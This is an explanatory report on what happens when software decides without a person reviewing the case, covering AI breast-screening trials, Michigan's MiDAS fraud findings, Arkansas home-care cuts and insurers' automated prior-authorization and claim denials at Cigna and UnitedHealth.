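Breast screening has produced much stronger evidence, but radiologists still read every mammogram in the largest trial. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas.

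In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) measured missed disease by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next round of screening, or within two years if no further round is due. They report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cases).

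The ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and the result narrowly met that test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates the result with the claim "Fewer missed cancer cases", since the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%.

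Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), but it had only 11 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and some might never have harmed the woman. Finding a cancer early can still be very valuable, but the trial hasn't yet shown how much of the increase in detection was useful.

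AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The MASAI trial is therefore good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most mammograms. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test what happens when none does.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

According to *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, Dembrower and colleagues used old Swedish mammograms in 2020 to simulate a "no radiologist" stream for women with low scores, and concluded that software could safely screen many women without a radiologist. AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, has since tested this during the screening of 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. It used a version of Transpara, the software MASAI also used.

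OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how AITIC applied two strategies to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the AI strategy, images scoring 1 to 7 were classed as normal without being read, and two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with AI support. Nearly two-thirds of the images (19,917) went unread under the AI strategy.

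| | Two radiologists without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that the other strategy missed | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that the standard readers found. Eleven were in images that nobody would have read, and the other 13 were in images that two radiologists read with AI support. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

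That total combines two changes with opposite effects. All 54 extra cancers must have come from the images that radiologists read, because an unread image can't lead to a recall. AI support probably helped radiologists find them. Removing the low-scoring images might also have helped, because cancer was more than twice as common in the remaining images and therefore, going by the study by Evans and colleagues, less likely to be missed. But the programme missed 11 cancers by leaving the low-scoring images unread. If it had used AI support for the high-scoring images and kept two readers for the low-scoring ones, it would have found about 239 cancers instead of 228.

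Removing the human therefore saved 39,834 readings but left 11 cancers undetected, or about 3,600 readings saved for each cancer missed. The standard strategy needed about 316 readings for each cancer it found. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use their time elsewhere. But better detection in the high-scoring third does not make the unread images safe, so the decision should count the 11 missed cancers as a separate harm.

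The AI strategy raised recalls by 14.8%, exceeding the researchers' limit of a 5% relative increase. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* incorrectly reports that the strategy passed this test. Based on the published percentages, about 220 more women had further tests, and 30 more were found to have cancer.

Every woman in AITIC also had the standard double reading, so none was put at risk by an unread image and the 11 cancers were found at once. They would have been found later in a programme that actually left those images unread. The trial's figures also can't include cancers that both strategies missed. The Córdoba radiologists had worked with AI since March 2021, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, so they may have read a little less well without it, as the Polish endoscopists perhaps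 did.

### How missed cases come to light

When nobody reads the images a system has cleared, a missed cancer comes to light only once the disease becomes apparent. A screening programme can match its records against a cancer registry to find women diagnosed with cancer after a clear result. A radiologist then has to review the old mammograms, because some of these cancers were not visible at the time and no reader would have caught them.

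Measuring the interval cancer rate takes years. MASAI enrolled participants from April 2021 to December 2022. Lund University says that all of them had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, and the results appeared in January 2026. Measuring deaths from breast cancer would take even longer, but Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for them.

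A single programme may also have too few interval cancers to reveal a problem. At the rate in MASAI's control group, a hypothetical programme screening 30,000 women would have about 53 interval cancers per round. If it stopped reading low-scoring images and missed 11 cancers, as in AITIC, the count would rise only to 64, even if all 11 caused symptoms before the next round. Chance alone typically moves a count of 53 by about 7 in either direction, so the programme couldn't be confident that anything had changed. If the 11 cancers grew slowly, the next screening might find them instead, and they would look like successful detections.

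Errors in other kinds of screening are less likely to be caught later. Missed retinopathy can be found at the next annual examination, though only a minority of patients attend on schedule. If a shadow on a chest X-ray is missed, the patient may not have another examination, and may go to a different hospital when symptoms develop. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals normally find such errors through discrepancy audits of radiologists' reports, which are impossible if no radiologist has written one. They doubt that incident reports could replace these audits, since staff report few problems with medical devices, and suggest having radiologists read a random selection of the cleared X-rays.

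### What the better-supported systems have in common

IDx-DR and the breast-screening software each answer a narrow question about a standard kind of image. In the IDx-DR trial, the developers locked the software before the study began, so nobody could adjust the threshold to suit the results. Researchers could also check the software's results independently, using expert graders for IDx-DR and biopsies and later diagnoses for breast screening. Patients flagged by the software can then see an eye specialist or have a second round of breast imaging.

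These features make errors countable and limit the harm from false alarms. Prescription renewal lacks them, so good results in screening are weak evidence of how well software renews prescriptions. A renewal can be wrong because of a blood result, another drug, a pregnancy or a change in the illness, so there is no single finding to look for. If the woman on lisinopril collapses at home, the doctors who treat her may not trace the collapse to the renewal, and no registry links the two.

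The absence of a clinician matters less when a patient who gets a clear result will be checked again. Patients with mild retinopathy come back in a year, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough to allow this. Someone who is discharged from the urgent skin cancer pathway with a melanoma may have no further appointment, and so depends much more on the software being right the first time.

### When the patients or the equipment change

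A threshold that works in one clinic may not work in another. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the primary care trial. Part of the drop came from a stricter standard, since the graders in the trial could see more of the retina than the software could. Abràmoff and colleagues also attribute it to poorer photographs by clinic staff and a less selected group of patients. Cloudy lenses affected about 10% of the patients whose results the researchers could analyse and 48% of those whose results they could not, so a clinic with many older patients should expect more failed images.

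Changing the camera can affect a system's accuracy as much as changing the patients. The makers of IDx-DR later paired an improved system with a cheaper handheld camera that covers less of the retina and gives less contrast. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new prospective study they ran at eight primary care sites in 2023. They were right to run it, because results from the old camera could not guarantee that the system would be accurate with the new one.

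AITIC is a more worrying example. Some women had ordinary digital mammograms, and others had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast. Nine of the 11 cancers in unread images were in tomosynthesis images. The rate of these cancers was about 1 in 1,000 unread tomosynthesis images, compared with 1 in 5,400 unread mammograms. Eleven cases are too few for a precise comparison, but a programme would be unwise to assume that the same cut-off is equally safe for both.

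For chest X-rays, Vasilev and colleagues found that the type of population explained almost all the variation between studies. Pooled sensitivity was 99.9% in general populations and 96.2% in hospital patients, while specificity fell from 100% to 70%. The pooled sensitivity for general populations is uncertain, because the three studies behind it had sensitivities of 99.9%, 97.2% and 66.7%. The fall in specificity is more plausible, because hospital patients often have old scars, implants or chronic disease, and software that looks for a normal chest will clear fewer of them.

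When software assesses skin lesions, NICE requires a healthcare professional to review its results for people with black or brown skin, to reduce the risk of missed or delayed cancer diagnoses. This keeps the human check for patients in whom the software's accuracy is less certain. A hospital could do the same for a new scanner or a new group of patients by having a doctor continue to read the images the software clears until the hospital has enough results to judge the software's accuracy for that scanner or group.

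## What happens when an insurance system decides with no one reviewing the case?

Whether an insurer should have paid a claim depends on the policy's rules and on facts that several people may have reported badly. No test can settle it the way a biopsy or later scan can often show whether screening software missed a cancer, so someone has to decide the cases again to find out how often software gets them wrong. Michigan did this for tens of thousands of fraud findings in its unemployment insurance programme. Software had made some of the findings alone and passed others to staff, so comparing the two groups is close to a natural experiment on removing the reviewer, although the claims were not about health care.

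### How Michigan's software found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, opened to claimants in October 2013. Until August 2015 it could accuse someone of fraud, decide the case and start collecting money without any employee taking part. A federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion in a suit by five people the state had accused.

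When an employer's wage records did not match a claimant's account, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days, or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded that she had deliberately misled the state. If she did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even when she also stated that she had not meant to give false information. Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS had no way of assessing. It followed fixed rules, called "logic trees", that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had written.

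The agency's arithmetic created some of the mismatches. When it had only an employer's total for a three-month quarter, it could spread the total evenly over the weeks. In a hypothetical case, a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and truthfully reports no wages for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, his wages come to $500 a week, so he appears to have worked while claiming benefits. The agency told Khadija Cole, one of the five plaintiffs, that she had earned $733.45 every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014.

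### Automated findings and findings that staff handled

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first decided the case | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,200) |
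| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,900) |

News coverage gave a higher figure for the automated findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases the state had checked so far. According to the Associated Press (2017), these were the roughly 20,000 computer-only cases that the agency reviewed in 2016. If they are among the 40,195, the agency must have reversed about three-quarters of the rest to reach 85% overall. The 93% figure is valid but covers only an early batch, so 85% is the figure to compare with 44%.

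The gap of 41 percentage points does not measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. Their cases may have had better evidence of fraud from the start, such as a detailed report from an employer. If so, some gap would have appeared even if the investigators had confirmed everything the computer sent them.

The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so accusations that investigators looked at and dropped are not in the table. Suppose, in a constructed example, that 850 of every 1,000 accusations were false in both groups, and that investigators never dropped a true one. They would have had to drop about 732 of the 850 false accusations to bring the share of false findings down to 44%, which means catching about six out of seven of the computer's mistakes. That is hard to believe, given how the staff made their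 decisions, so the two groups of cases probably differed to begin with. But without a count of the dropped accusations, nobody can work out what share of the mistakes investigators caught.

A reversed fraud finding was not necessarily wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases with some staff involvement. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In most of the reversed cases, the agency says, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, the evidence no longer met the required standard. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the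 employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't, so some of the people it cleared may have committed fraud.

A person may not have decided every case in the second row. MiDAS logged each case's progress and wrote "batch" wherever the software had moved the case to the next stage. An employee opened three fraud cases against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but according to the log, the software closed them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings. If a quarter of the cases in the second row were like Mendyk's, and the agency reversed 85% of those, it reversed only about 30% of the cases that people had decided. The gap in reversal rates between human and automated decisions would then be wider than the table suggests.

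Bad data may also have caused some of the errors. The agency had moved its records into MiDAS from a 30-year-old mainframe, and Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the conversion. Faulty records would have caused errors by both the software and the investigators.

### Why staff let so many findings stand

Even allowing for all this, investigators handled about 9,900 cases (one person could have several) that ended in a fraud finding the state later withdrew. That is a poor record for human review of such a serious accusation.

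The main reason seems to be that staff used the same logic trees as the software. If a claimant had not returned the questionnaire, the rules required a finding of fraud, so even a careful reviewer would repeat the computer's mistake. The averaged wages are the clearest case. Anyone who stopped to think could see that a quarterly total does not show which weeks a person worked, but the rules gave staff no room to object.

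Employees' names appear beside all but one entry in the log for the case of Michelle Davison, another plaintiff. The agency sent its questionnaire to an address in Flint where, she testified, she no longer lived, and a later notice came back undelivered. In December 2014 she called the agency with a new address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it issued another fraud finding. She won a late appeal in 2017. The returned notice strongly suggested that she had never seen the questionnaire she was supposed to have ignored, and a reviewer free to act on it could have called her.

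Contacting claimants changed some decisions once the agency tried it. In 15% of the reversals in the May 2017 count, staff had reached the claimant and learned something not in the file. In another 7.5%, the agency already had information that had arrived after the original decision.

A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and let an examiner make them. Under its proposal, though, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, requiring extra work for each correction made people accept more wrong suggestions, so the examiner's review might have been a weak safeguard. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive, though that reluctance might have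 spared many people.

According to a 2021 opinion in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, agency lawyer Stephen Geskey said he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". Staff later warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015. Monitoring totals let these employees get the system stopped, but nearly two years too late to override the decisions it had already made.

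### Notices, penalties and repayment

Accused claimants could have corrected many of these errors themselves if they had understood what was happening. The questionnaire did not mention that failing to respond would count as fraud. After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a demand for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of $7,095 in benefits. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the software sent a demand for payment and arranged to intercept their state and federal tax refunds, and the agency could garnish their wages.

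Many notices went to online accounts that people had no reason to open. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes Teddy Broe, who had stopped using his account because he was no longer receiving benefits. He lost his tax refunds in May 2015. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund while the dispute was unresolved. The agency later declared the findings void and returned the money.

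A federal appeals court saw the notices more favourably in 2023, in a ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. By then the suit concerned four people, and the court found that the state had sent each of them notices explaining how to protest, months or years before it took any money. The court held that two supervisors were immune from the suit because no earlier case had clearly forbidden such a procedure, but it did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Among the plaintiffs, Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails, and Mendyk admitted unintentionally reporting the wrong wages.

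The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public. The errors therefore would not have shown up as a loss in the state's finances, though the growth doesn't prove that the agency wanted false findings.

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes an agreement under which it would send fraud findings by post as well as email and delay collection during appeals. Trained staff had been reviewing every potential fraud case since August 2015.

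Compensation took much longer, coming roughly nine years after the state took people's money. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of due process, the right to notice and a hearing. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency had first estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people, but an earlier ruling had limited the suit to those who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that this left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. After fees, the claimants shared about $13.2 million, an average of about $4,100 each.

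### Home care in Arkansas

Michigan's investigators could in principle have looked beyond the computer's finding. Nurses in Arkansas lost that kind of discretion in 2016, when the state changed how it set hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Before the change, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to decide how many hours of help they needed. Afterwards, a nurse still visited and recorded the person's answers to a long assessment, but an algorithm used some of those answers to place the person in a group that determined their hours. Many people lost hours of care although their health had not improved.

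Someone had therefore examined every case but could not change the result. The software contained errors that a nurse might have noticed. Litigation revealed that a vendor had installed a version that failed to account for diabetes problems, and that the algorithm handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, mostly giving people too few hours. A nurse who had just watched a man struggle to get out of bed would have had good reason to doubt a cut in his care.

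The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts in 2017. A trial judge blocked the system in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. These rulings concerned how the state had adopted the algorithm, so they did not settle how many hours of care anyone needed or whether the nurses had judged this more accurately.

### Insurers that automate only approvals

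Health insurers generally describe a safer arrangement, in which software may approve a request but only a person may deny it. It is unclear how many work this way. In a January 2026 *Health Affairs* article, Michelle Mello and three Stanford colleagues examined insurers' use of AI, drawing on a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The survey covered 93 large health insurers in 16 states, and 84% of them used AI for some purpose, according to *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (Stanford Health Policy, 2026). *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), a brief based on the article, reports that 37% of the insurers surveyed used AI for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for utilization management, broadly defined. These figures count companies that use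 AI anywhere in the process, so they do not show what share of decisions software makes alone.

There is a good case for automatically approving requests that are almost certain to succeed, because the patient gains nothing by waiting for a nurse to review them and the nurse could spend the time on a harder case. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans for people on Medicare, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Ensemble Health Partners, a billing company for hospitals and doctors, says it has automated radiology requests with one national insurer. No one on either side handles the request, and an answer arrives within an hour. The company claims a 92% success rate without explaining what counts as success.

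The high approval rate also makes it easy to exaggerate how good the software is, because a program that approved every request would have matched the Medicare Advantage plans' decisions more than 93% of the time.

Stacie Sutter, a vice president at Ensemble, accepts that the software does not issue denials, but she objects that it selects which requests enter what she calls the "denial risk pathway". Ensemble makes its money by getting claims paid, so she is not neutral, but her point agrees with what former EviCore employees told ProPublica in 2024 about EviCore's adjustable threshold.

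### How a threshold can add denials

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests. Its software approves 8,000 and sends 2,000 to reviewers, who deny 20% of them, or 400. The insurer then raises the score needed for automatic approval, so that 3,000 requests go to reviewers. If they still deny 20%, denials rise to 600, even though the software has denied no requests and the reviewers have not become stricter.

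The true increase would probably be smaller. The extra 1,000 requests scored higher than the original 2,000, so reviewers should find them easier to approve. If they denied 8% of the extra requests, total denials would rise from 400 to 480.

Whether those 80 denials are good depends on how many of the requests should have been refused. Suppose that 40 of the extra 1,000 are for care the patient doesn't need. The reviewers refuse 32 of those 40 and wrongly refuse 48, or 5%, of the other 960. They judge most requests of both kinds correctly, yet 48 of their 80 denials are wrong because necessary requests far outnumber unnecessary ones. The doctor reviewing accurate software added more errors than she removed for the same reason.

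The insurer might still prefer the higher threshold because it avoids paying for 32 unnecessary treatments and, unless the patients appeal, 48 necessary ones. Patients bear the harm of wrong denials, and the other 920 people wait longer for their approvals. An insurer therefore has a financial reason to set the threshold higher than patients would want, but this is not evidence that EviCore or any other company has done so.

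To test a threshold fairly, an insurer could take requests that score just below it and randomly approve half without review. Independent physicians would then judge every request without knowing how it was decided. The comparison would show how many unnecessary treatments the reviewers prevented and how many necessary ones they refused. Michigan could have gathered the same kind of evidence about MiDAS by randomly assigning its cases to investigators.

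### Requests that software should not have approved

Much less is known about wrong approvals. They can expose patients to needless operations or to scans that lead to further tests, and they add to what everyone pays for insurance. But a patient whose request succeeds has no reason to appeal, and her doctor, who asked for the treatment, is unlikely to complain. Sutter says physicians do not review a random sample of the requests that software approves. If that is true across the industry, insurers have no direct measure of how often these approvals are wrong.

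Mello and colleagues describe evidence on how well insurers' AI works as scarce and report that many insurers do not document their models' accuracy. Mello has also complained that insurers say the public has vilified them unfairly but have not released the data that would support their case. The claim that automatic approval does no harm is therefore plausible for most simple requests but largely untested.

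Mello and colleagues propose using AI only for straightforward approvals and sending harder requests to a medical professional who has not seen an AI summary of the file or a recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time. The man who needs a back scan would at least have his request read by someone who starts with his doctor's note, which mentions his leg weakness, rather than with the software's poor rating.

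## Does a clinician's signature on a denial amount to an override?

Insurers that let software approve requests on its own often promise that only a clinician can deny one. That promise helps the man who needs a back scan only if the physician who signs his denial could have noticed his leg weakness and approved the scan. Her signature identifies who is responsible for the denial but doesn't show whether she had a real chance to change it.

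### What the reviewer needs

To override the software's poor rating, the physician needs time to read the man's file, and the file has to include his doctor's note as well as the form. She must be competent to judge what she reads, including what the leg weakness means. She needs the authority to approve the scan when the software or the insurer's written criteria point towards refusal. She must also be able to disagree without being penalised, for example with lower pay, a worse performance review or an evening spent catching up on her queue.

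If any of these is missing, the review is nominal, and more of the others doesn't make up for it. Arkansas's nurses met the patients in person but had no authority to change the hours of care. Michigan's investigators had the case files but had to follow the same rules as the computer. An insurer's physician with full authority and enough time still can't act on a note she never received.

An insurer can check some of these conditions from its own records. Its logs can show how long a reviewer kept a file open and whether she looked at the attachments, and its rules state what she may decide. Penalties for disagreement are harder to detect, because a company can discourage it without punishing anyone, for example by making an approval slower to enter than a denial.

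The time a physician needs to review a denial depends on the case. Rejecting a duplicate bill can take a few seconds, so a short average review time doesn't by itself prove that reviewers neglected the difficult cases. The test also doesn't measure accuracy, since a physician who could have overridden a denial may still sign a wrong one, and a denial that nobody read may be right.

### Cigna's batches of denials

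Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments that the insurer accepts for particular illnesses. Cigna applies it to bills for care that patients have already received. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former Cigna officials, reported that a computer flagged claims in which the diagnosis didn't match the procedure, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

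The average of 1.2 seconds per claim is slightly artificial, because claims were handled in batches and nobody looked at each one for 1.2 seconds. But the number of denials supports much the same conclusion. According to an internal scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she had less than 10 seconds for each. At five minutes per claim, she would have needed about 10,000 hours.

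By this account, the doctors lacked both time and the patients' records. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent for denial didn't include basic details such as the patient's race and gender. It is less clear whether the doctors lacked authority, since nothing in the reporting suggests that Cigna forbade them to remove a claim from a batch. Cigna did send them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The scorecard wasn't a penalty, but the doctors could see from it that Cigna was tracking this number.

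Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the system's development, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials. He defended this by saying that the list only picked out claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that checking each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. His argument has some merit, because a group of doctors can decide once that a test is useless for a given illness, and applying their rule to everyone may be fairer than thousands of hurried judgements. But in that case the doctors made the medical judgement when they wrote the list, and the later signature added nothing to it.

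A fixed list also fails patients whose circumstances its writers didn't foresee. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. A doctor with access to a patient's records can therefore still make a poor decision.

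Cigna's estimates help explain why it didn't want a fuller review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. At that price, proper review would have cost more than it saved. Cigna had been paying for all of these tests without looking at the files, so in practice it could either keep doing that or deny some claims unread.

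Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but declined to answer further questions. In a later statement to InsuranceNewsNet, Cigna said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost care and uses neither AI nor an algorithm. It added that nobody loses treatment, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when a claim is denied. ProPublica noted that it was unclear how many claims that went through PxDx were approved. Whether the matching counts as AI makes little difference here, because a doctor can sign the output of a simple list as mechanically as the output of a neural network.

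Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead at the end of March 2025. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), although Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, calls it a partial summary judgment. On a motion to dismiss, a judge mostly asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true, so the ruling did not determine how Cigna's doctors worked.

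Cigna's plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's reading of that requirement. In the judge's view, the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But he found that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge the PxDx system, because Cigna had given evidence that it never handled their claims.

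On August 24, 2026, Cigna and plaintiffs Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They asked the court for a schedule under which the plaintiffs would seek class-action status by October 29, 2026, and Cigna would respond in January 2027. Cigna had already produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027, so any verdict on ProPublica's account would come after that date.

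### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, and its subsidiary naviHealth reviews requests for post-acute care, the care patients need after leaving hospital. naviHealth's program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. When the plan intends to stop paying for a stay, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage.

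In a hypothetical case, the program predicts a stay of 16 days for a woman recovering from a broken hip. On day 14, her therapist writes that she still can't reach the bathroom alone. If a medical director reads this and extends her stay, the prediction was only advice. If the director signs a notice ending coverage on day 16 without reading the therapist's note, the prediction has in effect determined when coverage ends. An outsider who saw only the prediction, the notice and the signature couldn't tell whether the director had considered extending her stay.

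Patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth says the allegation rests on a "faulty premise" because the program does not make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) left that dispute for later in the case.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal law preempts them. He let the contract claims proceed because, under UnitedHealth's plan documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the coverage decisions. UnitedHealth then asked to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that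 the court refused in September 2025.

The March order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. It also covers the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care, going back to November 2017. Those records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the prediction, but the court has not found that they were. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had helped issue the notices, and argued that a few employees' accounts would therefore not show how the rest worked.

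The court did not make UnitedHealth disclose the program's data, rules or source code. The case may therefore establish whether physicians made the decisions, but not how accurate the program's predictions were. The plaintiffs don't necessarily need to prove that the predictions were inaccurate. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) argues that members overpaid for insurance because their premiums were supposed to buy a proper review of claims. On that theory, a nominal review harms a member even if the denial was medically correct.

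By August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar claims about prices filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a September 14 deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on class-action status.

### What the denial figures show about nH Predict

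The March order cites an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee. According to the court, the report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth began using the contractor and the program together, so naviHealth could have denied more claims because of the program, because of stricter criteria or because its managers wanted to cut spending. The higher rate also doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

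Later figures make it harder to blame nH Predict alone. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 19 Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions from June 2024. naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and refused 14% of those, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). naviHealth's refusal rates were far higher for long-term acute care hospitals (73%) and inpatient rehabilitation facilities (68%), according to another Becker's article, *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. But UnitedHealth has given sworn evidence, which the Minnesota court accepted, that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of hospital.

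Something else must therefore explain the very high denial rates. The 14% is not good evidence about nH Predict either, because it concerns whether patients get into a nursing facility, while the program estimates how long they will stay.

The inspector general's figures do cast doubt on the quality of the first review. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials of nursing-facility admission, insurers reversed 97% of them. This rate covers only the denials that someone appealed, so it is not an error rate. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* adds that an insurer may reverse a denial just to keep the case from reaching an independent reviewer, whose disagreement could lower the plan's quality rating. Even so, it is hard to believe that a physician carefully weighed each of these requests when a second review within the same system almost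 always reached the opposite answer.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy. In each state, CMS pays a technology company to review requests with the help of AI. Doctors may provide a service without requesting authorization, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

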